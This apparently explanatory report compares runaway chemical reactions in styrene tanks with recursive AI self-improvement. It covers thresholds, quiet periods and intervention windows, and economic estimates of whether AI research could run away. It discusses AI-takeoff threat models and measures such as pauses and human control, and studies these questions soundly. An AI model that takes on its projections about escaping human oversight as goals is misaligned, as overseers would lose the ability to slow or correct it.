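# Runaway chemical reactions and the timing of efforts to slow recursive AI improvement

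## Runaway reactions, self-improving AI and the argument that links them

A tank of styrene, the liquid used to make polystyrene, can warm slowly for days and then burst within minutes. Chemists call this a runaway reaction, which speeds up because its own heat or products build up faster than anything removes them. Cooling the tank is easy while it is warming slowly but nearly hopeless at the end. Some analysts expect AI systems that help build better AI systems to follow a similar course, with modest gains at first and very fast ones later. If AI research also has a slow early stage, it might be easy to slow down then too. The resemblance alone doesn't establish this, because it depends on facts about AI research as much as on chemistry.

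### A tank that warms itself

Styrene is a monomer, a small molecule that can link with others of its kind into long chains called polymers. This linking, called polymerisation, releases about 500 joules of heat per gram, enough to raise the liquid's temperature by some 280 °C if none of the heat escaped (Rowe, Arif and Moraleja Perez, *Shipping and Storing Polymerizable Substances*, 2022). In a cool tank the reaction is slow enough for nearly all the heat to escape through the walls, but in a warm tank it produces heat faster than the walls can remove it. According to the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), in *Cargo tank explosion and fire on board the chemical tanker Stolt Groenland* (2021), a runaway reaction usually starts above 65 °C. The ship's tank warmed by less than one degree over three days, then by twelve degrees in one day the following week. It ruptured the next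 morning, seven minutes after vapour began to escape.

The steepness comes from the way reaction rates depend on temperature. Molecules react only if they collide with enough energy to rearrange their bonds, and chemists call that minimum the activation energy. At room temperature few collisions reach it. The share that do rises almost exponentially as the liquid warms, a relation known as the Arrhenius law:

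rate ∝ e^(−E/RT)

where E is the activation energy, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. Take a reaction with an activation energy of 54 kilojoules per mole. Warming it from 27 °C to 37 °C doubles its rate, and warming it from 27 °C to 127 °C multiplies the rate more than two hundred times. Heat loss through the walls has no such exponential in it; it grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the tank and its surroundings. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov, who put this contest between heating and cooling into equations, spoke of a "self-accelerating surge of heat" in his Nobel lecture (Semenov (1956), *Some problems relating to chain reactions and to the theory of combustion*).

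Autocatalysis, in which a reaction's product speeds up its own production, is closely related to thermal runaway. When an ester breaks down in water, for example, it releases acid, which speeds up the breakdown. Styrene's feedback runs mainly through heat rather than through a product, but the reaction follows a similar pattern, with a rate that stays low for a long time and then rises steeply. The difference matters for stopping a reaction, because a remedy has to act on the feedback driving it. Semenov also worked on gas mixtures that ignite because free radicals, which are reactive fragments of molecules, multiply by branching. These mixtures can explode even when the vessel carries away all the heat, because cooling does not act on the branching itself.

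Producers protect styrene with an inhibitor, a substance that blocks a reaction when added in small amounts and is gradually used up. The usual one, 4-tert-butylcatechol (TBC), works at 10 to 15 parts per million. Radicals that can start a polymer chain form spontaneously in styrene all the time, and TBC neutralises them as they appear. Rowe and colleagues stress that this delays polymerisation but leaves the styrene reactive. The tank stays quiet while the inhibitor runs down, so a quiet tank may be safe or may have almost no inhibitor left.

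### AI systems that help to build AI

The idea that machines might improve machines in a similar runaway dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Later writers have widened the idea to include much weaker systems. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes even cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains soon dwindle. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses narrower terms. Its *Technical primer* (November 2026) defines "recursive self-improvement" as full automation of the process of improving AI, with no human needed, and calls everything short of that "AI R&D automation".

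Recursive AI improvement has been going on for years under the broad definition but has not started under the narrow one. This report uses the broad definition because it better suits a question about early stages. "Recursive AI improvement" will therefore mean AI systems doing part or all of the research that produces better AI. The AI loop is the resulting cycle, in which better AI does more AI research, which yields better AI.

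By late 2026, AI systems were doing a large part of the work in that cycle. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity. One recurring test asks a model to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. According to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* by the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and is aiming for a fully automated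 AI researcher by March 2028. The same article describes an experiment by the start-up Weco in which one AI agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and the result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years.

People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute, although in some projects AI systems now propose and test their own ideas.

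It is harder to say how much all this speeds up AI progress as a whole. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". In the sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. The estimate also covers only how much faster progress went over one year, not whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier, as a runaway would require. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the experimental literature, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and in limited settings get better at making further ones, but that reliable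 acceleration remains unproven. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that gains over a few generations need not continue.

Researchers in the field nevertheless take the possibility seriously. For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about timing and remedies, and the academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than the staff of leading companies. The sample is small and partly self-selected (the interviewers invited 182 people), so it shows little more than that the worry is common among people close to the work.

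### The intervention window

Whether a slow stage is of any use depends on how much of it remains once somebody has reacted. The intervention window is the period in which a measure can still take effect before the rapid phase, and its length is a subtraction:

window = time left − (delay in noticing + delay in deciding + delay in acting)

Time left means the time from a given moment to the rapid phase if nobody acts. Process engineers measure it as "time to maximum rate". Induction time, by contrast, runs from the start of the reaction to the rapid phase. A tank with an induction time of forty days has three days left on day thirty-seven.

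Suppose a styrene tank has six days left. The crew reads the thermometer every second day and waits for two high readings in a row before raising the alarm, which can take four days. The office ashore needs a day to reply, and getting fresh inhibitor on board and mixing it in takes two more. The delays add up to seven days, so the window is minus one day. Reading the thermometer daily cuts the first delay to two days and leaves a window of one day, with no change in the chemistry.

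For AI, the delays are longer and less clearly defined. Noticing a runaway process may require comparing several cycles of improvement, since one year of good progress could have many causes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), a mathematical model of the process, assumes half a year as a plausible length for one cycle, called the generation time. An observer who insists on seeing three cycles would then wait eighteen months before reaching a view. If the cycles speed up, the wait gets shorter, but so does the time left to act. Deciding what to do may involve company boards, legislatures and rival states. Even when there is enough time for a measure, it may have drawbacks that the subtraction leaves out.

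### Five premises

Damping here means any measure that weakens a feedback loop. In a chemical tank, it could be cooling or an inhibitor. For AI research, Ord lists careful monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly limits on capability gains, pauses at set levels of capability and bans on particular approaches.

1. The AI loop has a threshold beyond which it accelerates.
2. A slow stage comes before the acceleration.
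3. Damping costs less in the slow stage than it does later.
4. People can recognise the slow stage while it lasts.
5. The damping lasts, and it reaches the whole process.

If all five are true, there is an early period when people can intervene easily. The conclusion depends on all five. For example, people would have no time to act if no slow stage came before the threshold, and they would miss their chance if they couldn't recognise that stage.

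People already disagree about the threshold, including what determines it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that a runaway begins once AI systems are capable enough to automate AI research and development. In Burtsev's model, the loop becomes self-amplifying when the boost that better AI gives to further research exceeds the rate at which that research gets harder, which need not happen at any particular level of ability. The world in late 2026 is still short of full automation, but if Burtsev is right, AI research could have crossed the threshold while people were still choosing all the experiments.

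A slow stage is also harder to recognise. In Burtsev's model, amplification just past the threshold is so gentle that it looks like ordinary progress, so the quiet period some people hope for would be hard to detect. Rapid progress would not settle the question either, because more money and more computers can produce it without any self-amplification. With styrene, the stages can be told apart mostly by temperature, but AI research has no agreed equivalent.

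Slowing a chemical reaction early takes little cooling because a slow reaction gives off little heat. This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to AI. Slowing AI improvement means giving up research and revenue and losing ground to competitors, and these losses might be as large at the beginning as later on. Acting early could still require little sacrifice, but the reasons would have to be economic or political, and they would need their own evidence.

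A slowdown's reach also matters. An inhibitor protects only the liquid it has mixed with, and only until it runs out. Burtsev extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another and finds that the group can pass the threshold even if each laboratory alone would stay below it. Slowing one company may therefore leave the loop running. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and that all the leading laboratories would have to take part. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that there was "zero chance" of that happening.

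### What the comparison can contribute

The chain of five premises has no single author. It combines two separate literatures. The chemistry and engineering of runaway reactions is based on a century of experiments and many accidents, while the theory of self-improving AI relies mostly on models whose key quantities nobody has measured directly.

Earlier writers on AI usually drew on nuclear physics instead. AI Impacts explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that they compared AI to a pile of fissile material, which stays almost inert as its builders add to it and becomes highly reactive once it passes a critical mass. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described Enrico Fermi's first reactor in *Cascades Cycles Insight*. Its multiplication factor, the ratio of each generation of neutrons to the one before, was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. With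 a factor of 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky called the link to self-improving AI an "inexact analogy" and left it as an exercise for the reader.

Styrene is a closer match than a nuclear reactor in one respect, because the hotter it gets, the faster it heats up. AI capability would similarly contribute to its own growth, as both a result of research and a tool for doing more of it. In a reactor, by contrast, operators set the multiplication factor from outside by moving control rods, and to a first approximation the number of neutrons does not alter it. The styrene comparison also includes features that critical mass leaves out, such as a protective substance that runs down unseen and a crew that has days to read a thermometer.

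None of this is evidence about AI. The Arrhenius law holds because of how energy is spread among colliding molecules, and there is no reason to expect research teams or computer programs to obey it. A styrene tank has an early period when a runaway takes little effort to stop, but that does not make it any more likely that AI research has one. The analogy can suggest two questions to answer by studying AI research itself: what offsets gains there, as a tank's walls carry away heat, and which of the present restraints on the self-improvement loop might be running out while progress still looks ordinary.

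## The threshold and the quiet period in a chemical runaway

A warm tank either settles at a steady temperature or runs away, and chemists can calculate the threshold between the two outcomes. They can also calculate how long a tank past the threshold will look quiet, which may be days. Of the five premises, chemists can state exactly only the two about the threshold and the slow stage, and those exact statements show what somebody would have to look for in AI research.

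### Heat made and heat lost

In 1884 the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff argued that a combustible mixture reacts at every temperature and ignites at the one where the reaction makes heat as fast as the surroundings carry it away. Forty years passed before anyone put this into mathematics. Semenov (1942), in *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*, recalls that he did so in 1927 and 1928 without having read van 't Hoff. He started from electrical insulators, which conduct better as they warm and so heat up further, until they melt through.

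Semenov's simplest case is a vessel with the same temperature T throughout, as in a well-stirred tank, and walls held at a temperature T₀. The heat that stays in the tank is the heat made minus the heat lost:

C dT/dt = W e^((T − T₀)E/RT₀²) − H(T − T₀)

C is the heat needed to warm the whole tank by one degree, W is the reaction's heat output at wall temperature, and H is the heat that escapes per second for each degree the tank is hotter than its walls. The exponential is the Arrhenius law, simplified for small temperature differences. For styrene 25 °C above its surroundings, the simplification overstates the reaction rate by about a fifth, which is close enough for finding the threshold.

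RT₀²/E is the temperature rise that multiplies the reaction rate by e, or about 2.7. For styrene near 45 °C, it is about 10 °C, assuming an activation energy of 84 kilojoules per mole. This fits the rule of thumb that a reaction usually goes two to three times faster for every 10 °C rise, given in *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a handbook from ESCIS, the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission.

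The equation becomes much simpler with this rise as the unit of temperature. Let θ be the number of units by which the tank is hotter than its walls, so that θ = 1 means about 10 °C for styrene. Let τ be time measured in cooling times, where one cooling time (C/H) is how long a tank with no reaction in it takes to lose 63% of its excess heat. Dividing the whole equation by H·RT₀²/E then gives

dθ/dτ = δe^θ − θ

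The first term is the heat produced and the second is the heat lost. The single number δ combines all the details of the liquid, the vessel and the cooling. It is the heat output at wall temperature divided by the heat the walls remove when the tank is one unit hotter than they are.

At a steady temperature the two terms are equal, so δ = θe^(−θ). The right-hand side is zero at θ = 0, rises to a maximum at θ = 1 and then falls again, because its slope is (1 − θ)e^(−θ). Its value at the maximum is 1/e, or 0.368. A tank with a larger δ has no steady temperature at all, and it will run away even if it starts as cool as its walls. With a smaller δ there are two temperatures at which heat made equals heat lost. Suppose that δ is 0.2 and that the surroundings are at 45 °C:

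| θ | Temperature | Heat made | Heat lost | What the tank does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 °C | 0.20 | 0 | warms |
| 0.26 | 47.6 °C | 0.26 | 0.26 | stays put |
| 1 | 55 °C | 0.54 | 1.00 | cools |
| 2 | 65 °C | 1.48 | 2.00 | cools |
| 2.54 | 70.4 °C | 2.54 | 2.54 | balances, but unstably |
| 3 | 75 °C | 4.02 | 3.00 | warms ever faster |

The balance at 47.6 °C is stable. If something warms the tank to 55 °C, the tank loses heat faster than the reaction produces it and cools back to 47.6 °C. At 70.4 °C, slight cooling returns the tank to 47.6 °C, while slight warming starts a runaway. This upper balance point is the temperature of no return for this tank and this cooling system. Semenov gave it only a footnote, because the gas in his vessels started at wall temperature and could get that hot only if someone heated it artificially, for example by compressing it. A stored liquid can reach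 that point more easily, for instance if someone loads it hot.

In *Determination of the Self-Accelerating Decomposition Temperature (S.A.D.T.) from Thermal Stability Data*, Mores, Nolan and O'Brien use "temperature of no return" for a different point, where the curve for heat produced just touches the line for heat lost, which is θ = 1 in the scaled equation. The two definitions agree for a tank exactly at the threshold, but a tank with spare cooling can recover from well above θ = 1, as the table shows.

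Spare cooling capacity provides a smaller safety margin than it seems to. If the surroundings of this tank warm by about 6 °C, the heat output at wall temperature grows by a factor of 1.84, δ rises from 0.2 to 0.368, and the steady state disappears. Just before that, the tank is at about 61 °C, only ten degrees hotter than its walls.

The change at the threshold can be abrupt. Semenov reports a calculation by his colleague O. M. Todes in which a 0.14% difference in gas pressure separated a slow reaction from an explosion. Reactions that multiply through free radicals instead of heat have similar thresholds. In his Nobel lecture, Semenov described phosphorus vapour that can sit in contact with oxygen for days without a trace of reaction. A small change in the oxygen pressure or the size of the vessel can then set off a violent reaction, as can removing a few fine metal wires that had been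 absorbing the radicals. Below its threshold, the phosphorus would stay quiet indefinitely if nobody changed the conditions, unlike a runaway that is still in its slow stage.

A process can reinforce itself without having such a clear threshold. Semenov found that the boundary between steady and explosive behaviour blurs if a self-heating reaction releases little heat or if its rate depends only weakly on temperature.

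The calculation also assumes steady surroundings. Novozhilov (2018), in *Kinetic effects in thermal explosion with oscillating ambient conditions*, simulated a layer of reactive material whose surface temperature rises and falls, as it might over a day or a year. Material that was below the threshold at a constant temperature could still explode if the swings were large enough. Using up the reactant made little difference to the limit.

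### Why large tanks are more dangerous

A reaction makes heat throughout the liquid, but the heat can leave only through the surface. Doubling every dimension of a tank gives it eight times the volume and four times the surface, so each square metre of wall has to carry away twice as much heat. If nothing else changes, δ doubles, and the tank in the table would go from 0.2 to 0.4, past the threshold of 0.368.

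If nobody stirs the liquid, size matters even more. Heat from the middle has to travel through the material before it reaches a wall, and the middle gets hotter than the edge. For a flat layer of thickness 2r that makes heat at a uniform rate u, the centre is hotter than the surface by

ur²/2λ

where λ is the material's thermal conductivity. Doubling the thickness therefore quadruples the temperature difference. Semenov's colleague David Frank-Kamenetskii worked out what happens when the reaction also speeds up wherever the material is hotter. He replaced the cooling at the walls with conduction through the material, which gives a version of δ that grows with the square of the thickness or radius. The largest value that still allows a steady state is 0.88 for a flat layer, 2.00 for a long cylinder and 3.32 for a sphere. A sphere can tolerate more because heat leaves its centre in every direction.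 None of these limits should be compared with 0.368, which measures the reaction against wall cooling and not against conduction.

Frank-Kamenetskii used his theory and measurements of how fast nitrous oxide breaks down to calculate that the gas should ignite by itself at very high temperatures. Zeldovich and Yakovlev, two other colleagues of Semenov's, then observed this ignition. At a pressure of 590 millimetres of mercury, the calculated ignition temperature was 1,130 kelvin and the observed one was 1,100. For hydrogen and chlorine, whose chemistry was less well understood, the calculation was accurate only to within a factor of about two on the δ scale.

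A substance therefore has no danger temperature of its own. Mores and colleagues calculated the lowest surrounding temperature at which 220 litres of di-tert-butyl peroxide, an unstable industrial chemical, would run away. Their answers ranged from 61 °C to 103 °C, depending on the shape of the container and on whether they used Frank-Kamenetskii's model or one that also allows for resistance to heat flow at the surface. When they enlarged a vessel beyond a certain size, some of the calculations had no solution because heat could not escape from the middle fast enough, however cold the surroundings were. They warn against applying small-package test results to a large tank. Andriani, Pio and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating the thermal stability of chemicals and systems* that the "onset temperature" laboratories report for a decomposition similarly depends on vessel size, cooling and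 stirring. It also depends on the instrument, since a more sensitive one detects the same reaction at a lower temperature.

### How much time is left

The further a tank is past its threshold, the shorter its quiet period. For a tank that starts at wall temperature, the scaled equation gives a runaway after just over two cooling times if δ is twice the threshold value, and after about forty if δ is only 1% above it. The second wait is longer because the tank heats very slowly near θ = 1, where it loses heat almost as fast as it makes it. In practice, the reaction would use up some of the reactant during such a long wait, which could delay the runaway further or prevent it.

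Engineers usually work with a shorter, more cautious estimate of the time left, which assumes that no heat escapes. That assumption is nearly true of a large vessel whose cooling has failed. *The Thermal Risk of Autocatalytic Decompositions* (Dien, Fierz and colleagues, 1994) treats any reactor over one cubic metre as uncooled unless it has active cooling, because so little heat escapes by itself.

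The formula takes only a few steps. Let g be the present rate of temperature rise in degrees per day, and let u be the further rise from now on, measured in units of RT²/E. Without cooling, the rate of rise grows in proportion to e^u:

du/dt = (g ÷ RT²/E) e^u

Moving e^u to the left and integrating from the present moment gives

1 − e^(−u) = t × (g ÷ RT²/E)

As the temperature runs away, u becomes very large and the left-hand side approaches 1. The time left is therefore

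time left = (RT²/E) ÷ g

A styrene tank at 45 °C that is warming by one degree a day has about ten days left. At two degrees a day it would have five.

The same equation gives the time remaining at each temperature during those ten days. Each rise of one unit, or 10 °C, divides the remaining time by e (about 2.7). When the tank has warmed from 45 °C to 55 °C, 63% of the time (1 − e^(−1)) has passed and 3.7 days remain. At 65 °C, 1.4 days remain, at 75 °C twelve hours, and at 85 °C a little over four hours. ESCIS says the time falls to a half or a third for each 10 °C. It also notes that a runaway is typically very slow at first, so people who recognise it early have considerable time to take preventive measures.

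Very little of the material reacts during this period. In Semenov's gases, less than 1% had reacted by the time of the explosion. When nearly two thirds of the time has passed in styrene, the temperature has risen by only 10 °C out of a possible 280 °C, which means less than 4% of the liquid has reacted. Measuring how much styrene remains would therefore be a poor way to tell how far the runaway has progressed.

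The formula needs the rate at which the tank makes heat, but while the cooling works, the observed temperature rise depends on heat made minus heat lost. The tank with δ = 0.2 holds steady at 47.6 °C, so its observed rate of rise is zero, and dividing by that rate would suggest the time left is infinite. But the tank makes enough heat to warm itself by 0.26 units in each cooling time. If the cooling failed completely, the time left would be 1 ÷ 0.26, or just under four cooling times.

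The estimate is also sensitive to errors in the laboratory data. Dien and colleagues found that a 1% error in the activation energies shifted the calculated time by up to about 15%. Safety engineers allow for such errors by finding the temperature at which 24 hours would be left before a runaway and keeping the process well below it, often by ten degrees.

### Three causes of a quiet period

The quiet period described so far comes from self-heating, in which the temperature rises slowly at first. A reaction can also start slowly because it depends on a product that is still scarce, or because an inhibitor is slowing it. All three cases look much the same, with a long stretch in which little seems to happen and then a sudden rise. But something different is changing during the quiet period in each case, so an observer would need to measure different things.

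Self-heating is the easiest to track because temperature drives the reaction, and a thermometer measures it directly. Someone who knows how much heat the cooling is removing can use the readings to estimate how much time is left.

In autocatalysis the driving quantity is a product of the reaction. Let x be the fraction of the material that has turned into product. The reaction needs both the product, x, and some unreacted material, 1 − x:

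dx/dt = kx(1 − x)

With k = 1 per day and a starting fraction of 0.0001, the solution is

x/(1 − x) = 0.0001 × e^t

to a very close approximation, with t in days. Half the material has reacted when the left-hand side equals 1, which takes 9.2 days. After two thirds of that time, about 6.1 days, the fraction is still only 4.4%. Two days later it is 25%, and the reaction is fastest at the halfway point.

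The product grows by a factor of about 2.7 every day from the beginning, and the mechanism doesn't change when the curve turns upwards. An instrument that could detect one part in ten thousand would show the growth from the first day, but one that can't detect less than 1% would show nothing until day 4.6, after half the time to the midpoint has passed. Starting with ten times as much product would bring the midpoint forward by 2.3 days.

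Real autocatalytic decompositions release heat too, and the heat speeds them up further. This is why a temperature alarm can warn so late. Suppose the reaction in the example would warm its material by 280 °C in all, as styrene's does, with a rate that grows by a factor of e for every 10 °C, and suppose that no heat escapes. It now runs away after 5.3 days. Compare it with an ordinary self-heating reaction that also takes 5.3 days:

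| Rise in temperature | Time left, self-heating | Time left, autocatalysis |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3 days | 5.3 days |
| 1 °C | 4.8 days | 1.9 days |
| 10 °C | 2.0 days | 6 hours |
| 20 °C | 17 hours | 1.3 hours |

An alarm set to go off after a rise of 10 °C gives two days' warning for the reaction without autocatalysis but only six hours for the autocatalytic one. For most of the autocatalytic reaction's quiet period, the product, which is also the catalyst, multiplies in amounts too small to release noticeable heat. By the time the temperature noticeably rises, the tank already contains a great deal of catalyst. Dien and colleagues conclude that temperature alarms are useful only for reactions without autocatalysis.

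Their experiments with 2,4-dinitrophenol, which decomposes in this way, also show that cooling doesn't undo progress toward a runaway. They held samples at 240 °C for part of the usual delay, let them cool, and heated them to 240 °C again. The reaction accelerated sooner the second time, and the two hot periods added up to nearly the same delay as for a fresh sample heated without a break. Cooling had paused the reaction but left the catalyst intact. They point out that factories often leave the residue of one distillation in the vessel and mix it with the next batch, which then decomposes sooner because it already contains catalyst.

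Even explosives can show this kind of delay. Semenov cites experiments in which trinitrotoluene and nitroglycerine in closed flasks took as long as five to ten hours to explode. He attributes the delay to a slow build-up at constant temperature that had to go far enough for self-heating to take over.

Predicting the delay requires knowing how strong the autocatalysis is. Zink, Kimpel and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of long-term stabilities of weak autocatalytically decomposing substances*, studied a nitro-aromatic compound that a plant might need to store at 130 °C. They calculated that an uncooled tank would run away after about 7,500 hours (ten months) if they ignored autocatalysis, and after 4,300 hours (about six months) if they included it. A worst-case calculation, which assumes that the compound decomposes from the start at the fastest rate autocatalysis could produce, gave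 48 hours. Ignoring autocatalysis overstated the time by three quarters, while the worst-case calculation would have ruled out storage that the more detailed model could support. The 4,300-hour figure applies only to the composition they tested, since impurities can change the delay considerably.

The quiet period is most deceptive when an inhibitor is holding the reaction back, because the temperature and the amount of product need not change noticeably while the inhibitor runs down. Zink and colleagues give the example of acrylates, monomers that manufacturers stabilise much as they do styrene. Acrylates give off almost no heat while any stabiliser remains, and then their heat output rises rapidly. If the inhibitor disappears at a constant rate, the time until the protection ends is the remaining stock divided by that rate. A stock of 12 units that falls by 0.4 units a day lasts thirty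 days. On day twenty-nine the temperature may be the same as on day one, and only a measurement of the remaining inhibitor would show the difference.

Chemists can distinguish some of these cases by holding a small sample at constant temperature and recording its heat output. The output of an ordinary reaction is highest at the start and falls as the reactant is used up, while an autocatalytic reaction speeds up even at constant temperature. At 250 °C, the output of Zink's nitro-aromatic compound rose from about 5 watts per kilogram to 90 over about 28 hours. A standard test that steadily heats the sample had not clearly shown the autocatalysis. However, stabilised acrylates behave much like autocatalytic substances in such tests, so the heat curve alone may not show whether a catalyst is building up or an inhibitor is running out. An investigator has to know the chemistry or measure the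 relevant substance directly.

Semenov had another way to test whether heat caused a particular explosion. Self-heating can cause an explosion only if the reaction time is short enough relative to the time the vessel takes to cool. For a thin mixture of hydrogen and oxygen under ultraviolet light, he calculated that a thermal explosion would require a reaction time no more than about 750 times the cooling time. The measured ratio was about 47,000, but the mixture still ignited, so the cause had to be something other than heat, in this case branching chains of radicals.

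Several causes can also follow one another in the same tank. In stored styrene, the inhibitor runs out first and then self-heating takes over, so a crew that logs only the temperature can respond only during the second stage.

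## Whether AI research has a comparable threshold

Economic models of AI research contain a threshold, and estimates of where AI research stands fall on both sides of it, with wide margins of error. But in these models, crossing the threshold makes much less immediate difference than it does in a tank of styrene, and a lot is already happening before the rapid phase begins.

### Research that feeds on itself

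Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given set of computer chips can do with it. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving the software. Then

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the penalty for parallel work. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, so with λ = 0.6, twice as many of them make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort stays constant and β is 0.25, each doubling of A lowers its percentage growth rate by 16%.

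The loop closes when AI does the research. The amount of research labour is then the number of chips, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them, so R = CA. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* substitutes this into Jones's equation and holds C constant:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β) = kA^p

Here k collects the constants, and p = 1 + λ − β is the growth exponent. If p = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling of A takes the same time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if p is below 1, each takes more. The threshold is therefore λ = β, or equivalently r = 1, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio.

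Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates the two outcomes with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One researcher starts alone, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the workforce doubles each time but the work triples. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continues, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both cases, but in the second case the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed.

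The returns ratio is also the number of times A doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, so it can be measured before AI takes over the research. It is about 0.63 in the first example and 1.7 in the second. The notation in this literature is easy to confuse, because Ord writes r for the exponent called p here, and some of Forethought's work uses p for something else.

The growing difficulty of finding ideas slows AI research much as heat loss slows a tank's warming, but heat loss removes heat already in the tank, while harder problems don't take away efficiency already gained. A tank below its threshold therefore settles at a steady temperature, whereas AI research below its threshold keeps improving, with each doubling taking longer than the last. The model also has no equivalent of the temperature of no return. A hot enough tank can produce heat faster than it loses it because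 heat production rises exponentially with temperature and heat loss rises only linearly. In Jones's equation both effects are powers of A, so whichever is stronger at the start stays stronger at every level of A. A particular level of capability could be a point of no return only if λ, β or the share of research done by AI changed along the way, as they probably would.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

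Measuring r requires the growth rates of AI software efficiency and of the research effort behind it. The best data in 2025 came from image recognition, where the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard had halved about every nine months. The research group Epoch AI compared this with the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems.

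Forethought first raised these figures to between 1 and 4, because better software also gives AI new abilities that efficiency measurements miss. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers were also getting more chips during the period when the historical gains were made.

A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts from 1.4, doubles it for the extra abilities, and raises it again, to about 4, for improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would grow more slowly, and to 1.7 because, with hardware fixed in scale, researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements that each new scale makes available. Allowing for software getting closer to its limits brings the figure to 1.2. The corrections nearly triple the measured value and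 then reduce it to less than the original, so the result depends at least as much on judgement as on the data.

The newest estimate is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). It relies mainly on the cost of running a model rather than training one, because running costs determine how many AI researchers a given set of chips can support. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier results, including two that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published with Epoch AI in 2025.

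| What improved | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software, with compute fixed | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Only the language-model range is entirely above 1, and it comes from years when computing power was growing fast. The other ranges leave open whether AI research would run away or fizzle.

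Forethought used its range to simulate how fast AI would improve once it had fully automated AI research, assuming no new chips. It defined full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. From the simulations, it estimated a roughly 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress at the recent pace in a single year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would make more than ten. The recent pace includes gains from new hardware. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

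### A threshold before full automation

All of these simulations begin with AI already doing everything, which was not yet the case in late 2026. Two papers from that autumn address whether the loop could sustain itself while people still do part of the work.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a chip yields on those tasks. Neither can sustain an acceleration alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually hold back everything else. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks without any added labour. Each kind of progress has its own returns ratio, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1.

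Tadepalli bases the capability estimate on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After excluding gains from more computing power, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, with returns of 1.07. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs, but Tadepalli warns that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this as the probability of an explosion. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

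Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the threshold in a form that applies at any stage of automation. It is crossed when a 1% rise in A raises the rate of improvement by more than 1%, counting every route by which better AI helps further research. Above the threshold, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

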